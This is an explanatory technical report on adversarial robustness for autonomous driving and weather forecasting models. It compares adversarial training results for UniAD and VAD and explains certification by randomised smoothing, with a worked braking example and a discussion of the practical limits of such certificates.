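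Under the strongest standard attack, the training lowered UniAD's planning error from 2.55 to 1.78 metres, but error on normal images rose from 1.08 to 1.28 metres. At those values, the training lowers overall average error only if attacks affect more than about 21% of driving. Preventing rare crashes could justify the training even if attacks were much less common, but the average error doesn't show how many crashes the training prevents.

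The benefit for VAD is less clear. Its error fell by at most 0.11 metres in the published table, but by 0.58 metres according to the text. In the table, the trained VAD also has a lower error under one attack (0.89 metres) than on normal images (1.08 metres), so it is uncertain how much the training reduces accuracy on normal images.

The paper also tested attacks designed for the new defence. When the attacker added noise inside UniAD and aimed it at the planner, training reduced the error by 3.49 metres, or 58%. This implies about 2.5 metres remained, more than twice the original error on normal images. The method used three rounds of this training, each taking a full day on eight high-end GPUs.

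In a closed-loop simulator, an attack lowered VAD's driving score from 37.7 to 25.6. The score after training is 35.4 in the table but 26.9 in the text, so training recovered either most of the lost score or very little of it.

### What a certificate has to guarantee

A certificate proves that no perturbation within a stated limit can change the decision, whereas tests can show only that known attacks fail. For a cascade, the proof must combine bounds from each stage. Suppose that an input change of size up to C can alter each upstream probability by at most S, and that changes of up to S in those probabilities can alter the final score by at most E. If E is smaller than the distance between the original score and the decision threshold, no input change of size up to C can change the decision.

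Randomised smoothing can supply the upstream part. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times and averages the model's answers. If the average probability is p, Yang and colleagues show that an input change of total size C leaves it between:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − C/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + C/σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. "Total size" here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

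For example, two detectors smoothed with σ = 0.5 assign probabilities of 0.90 and 0.80 to a pedestrian. The car brakes if the average probability is at least 0.60.

| Size of the input change | Lowest first probability | Lowest second probability | Lowest average | Braking guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | yes |
| 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.71 | yes |
| 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.52 | no |

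The last row does not prove that an attack exists, because the calculation assumes the worst case for each detector separately, and there may be no single change to the image that causes both. More complicated downstream stages are harder to certify. Yang and colleagues prove that for general networks of logical rules, certification is at least as hard as a class of counting problems with no known fast solution.

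### Smoothing a whole black box

A defender can also treat the entire cascade as one black box. The defender runs it on many noisy copies of the input and uses the majority decision. If p is a lower confidence limit on the share of runs that give this decision, and p is above one half, no change smaller than the following radius can reverse the majority:

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

This method needs no gradients, so it would work with TempestExtremes. The guarantee applies to the majority decision, not to a single run. If 10,000 runs all agree, R is about 3.2σ at 99.9% confidence.

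This radius is very small for a weather forecast because the input is so large. If σ is 0.1 standard deviations of each variable, a noise level at which one AI model still predicted Hurricane Florence's track well, R is at most 0.32. An attacker could reach that radius by changing each of the 10.8 million values in GraphCast's input by only 0.0001 standard deviations. If one forecast took a minute, 10,000 would take about a week. According to Imgrund and colleagues, certifiably robust weather models are not yet available.

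Certificates for smaller stages are more practical but still limited. *TrajRS* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) certifies models that predict where pedestrians will walk. In one example, the predictions of two of the four models were guaranteed to stay within an average of 2 metres of the true path if the total change to the recorded positions was at most 0.73 metres. Spread evenly over eight past positions of one person, that is about 0.26 metres each. The other two models had no certificate at the 2-metre distance. The calculation uses the pedestrian's true future path, so it works on recorded data but cannot certify a prediction while a car is driving.

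At the highest noise level, smoothing raised MemoNet's error from 0.21 to 0.59 metres but slightly improved Trajectron++'s accuracy. *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (2024) similarly bounds a predictor's outputs when its input contains detection and tracking errors. A complete certificate would also have to bound those errors when someone attacks the camera.

*LipSSD* (2026) describes an earlier smoothing method for object detection that needs 2,000 runs for each result, which would be 60,000 runs per second at 30 frames per second. Another method avoids repeated runs by calculating limits through the network, but the example given is a runway detector that uses images of only 128 by 128 pixels.

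Engineers can instead measure a perception model's errors and calculate every state the rest of the system could reach with errors of that size. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) warns that if the error limits are too loose, the excess accumulates over time. Limits measured on ordinary data also do not cover larger errors that an attacker causes deliberately.

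*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, finds that public evidence for the safety of end-to-end driving systems still consists mainly of benchmark results. It predicts that practical systems will also need software that monitors or limits the learned planner while the car is driving. Such a monitor could be simple enough to verify even when the planner is not, but it would protect the car only if it received data that the attacker could not alter.
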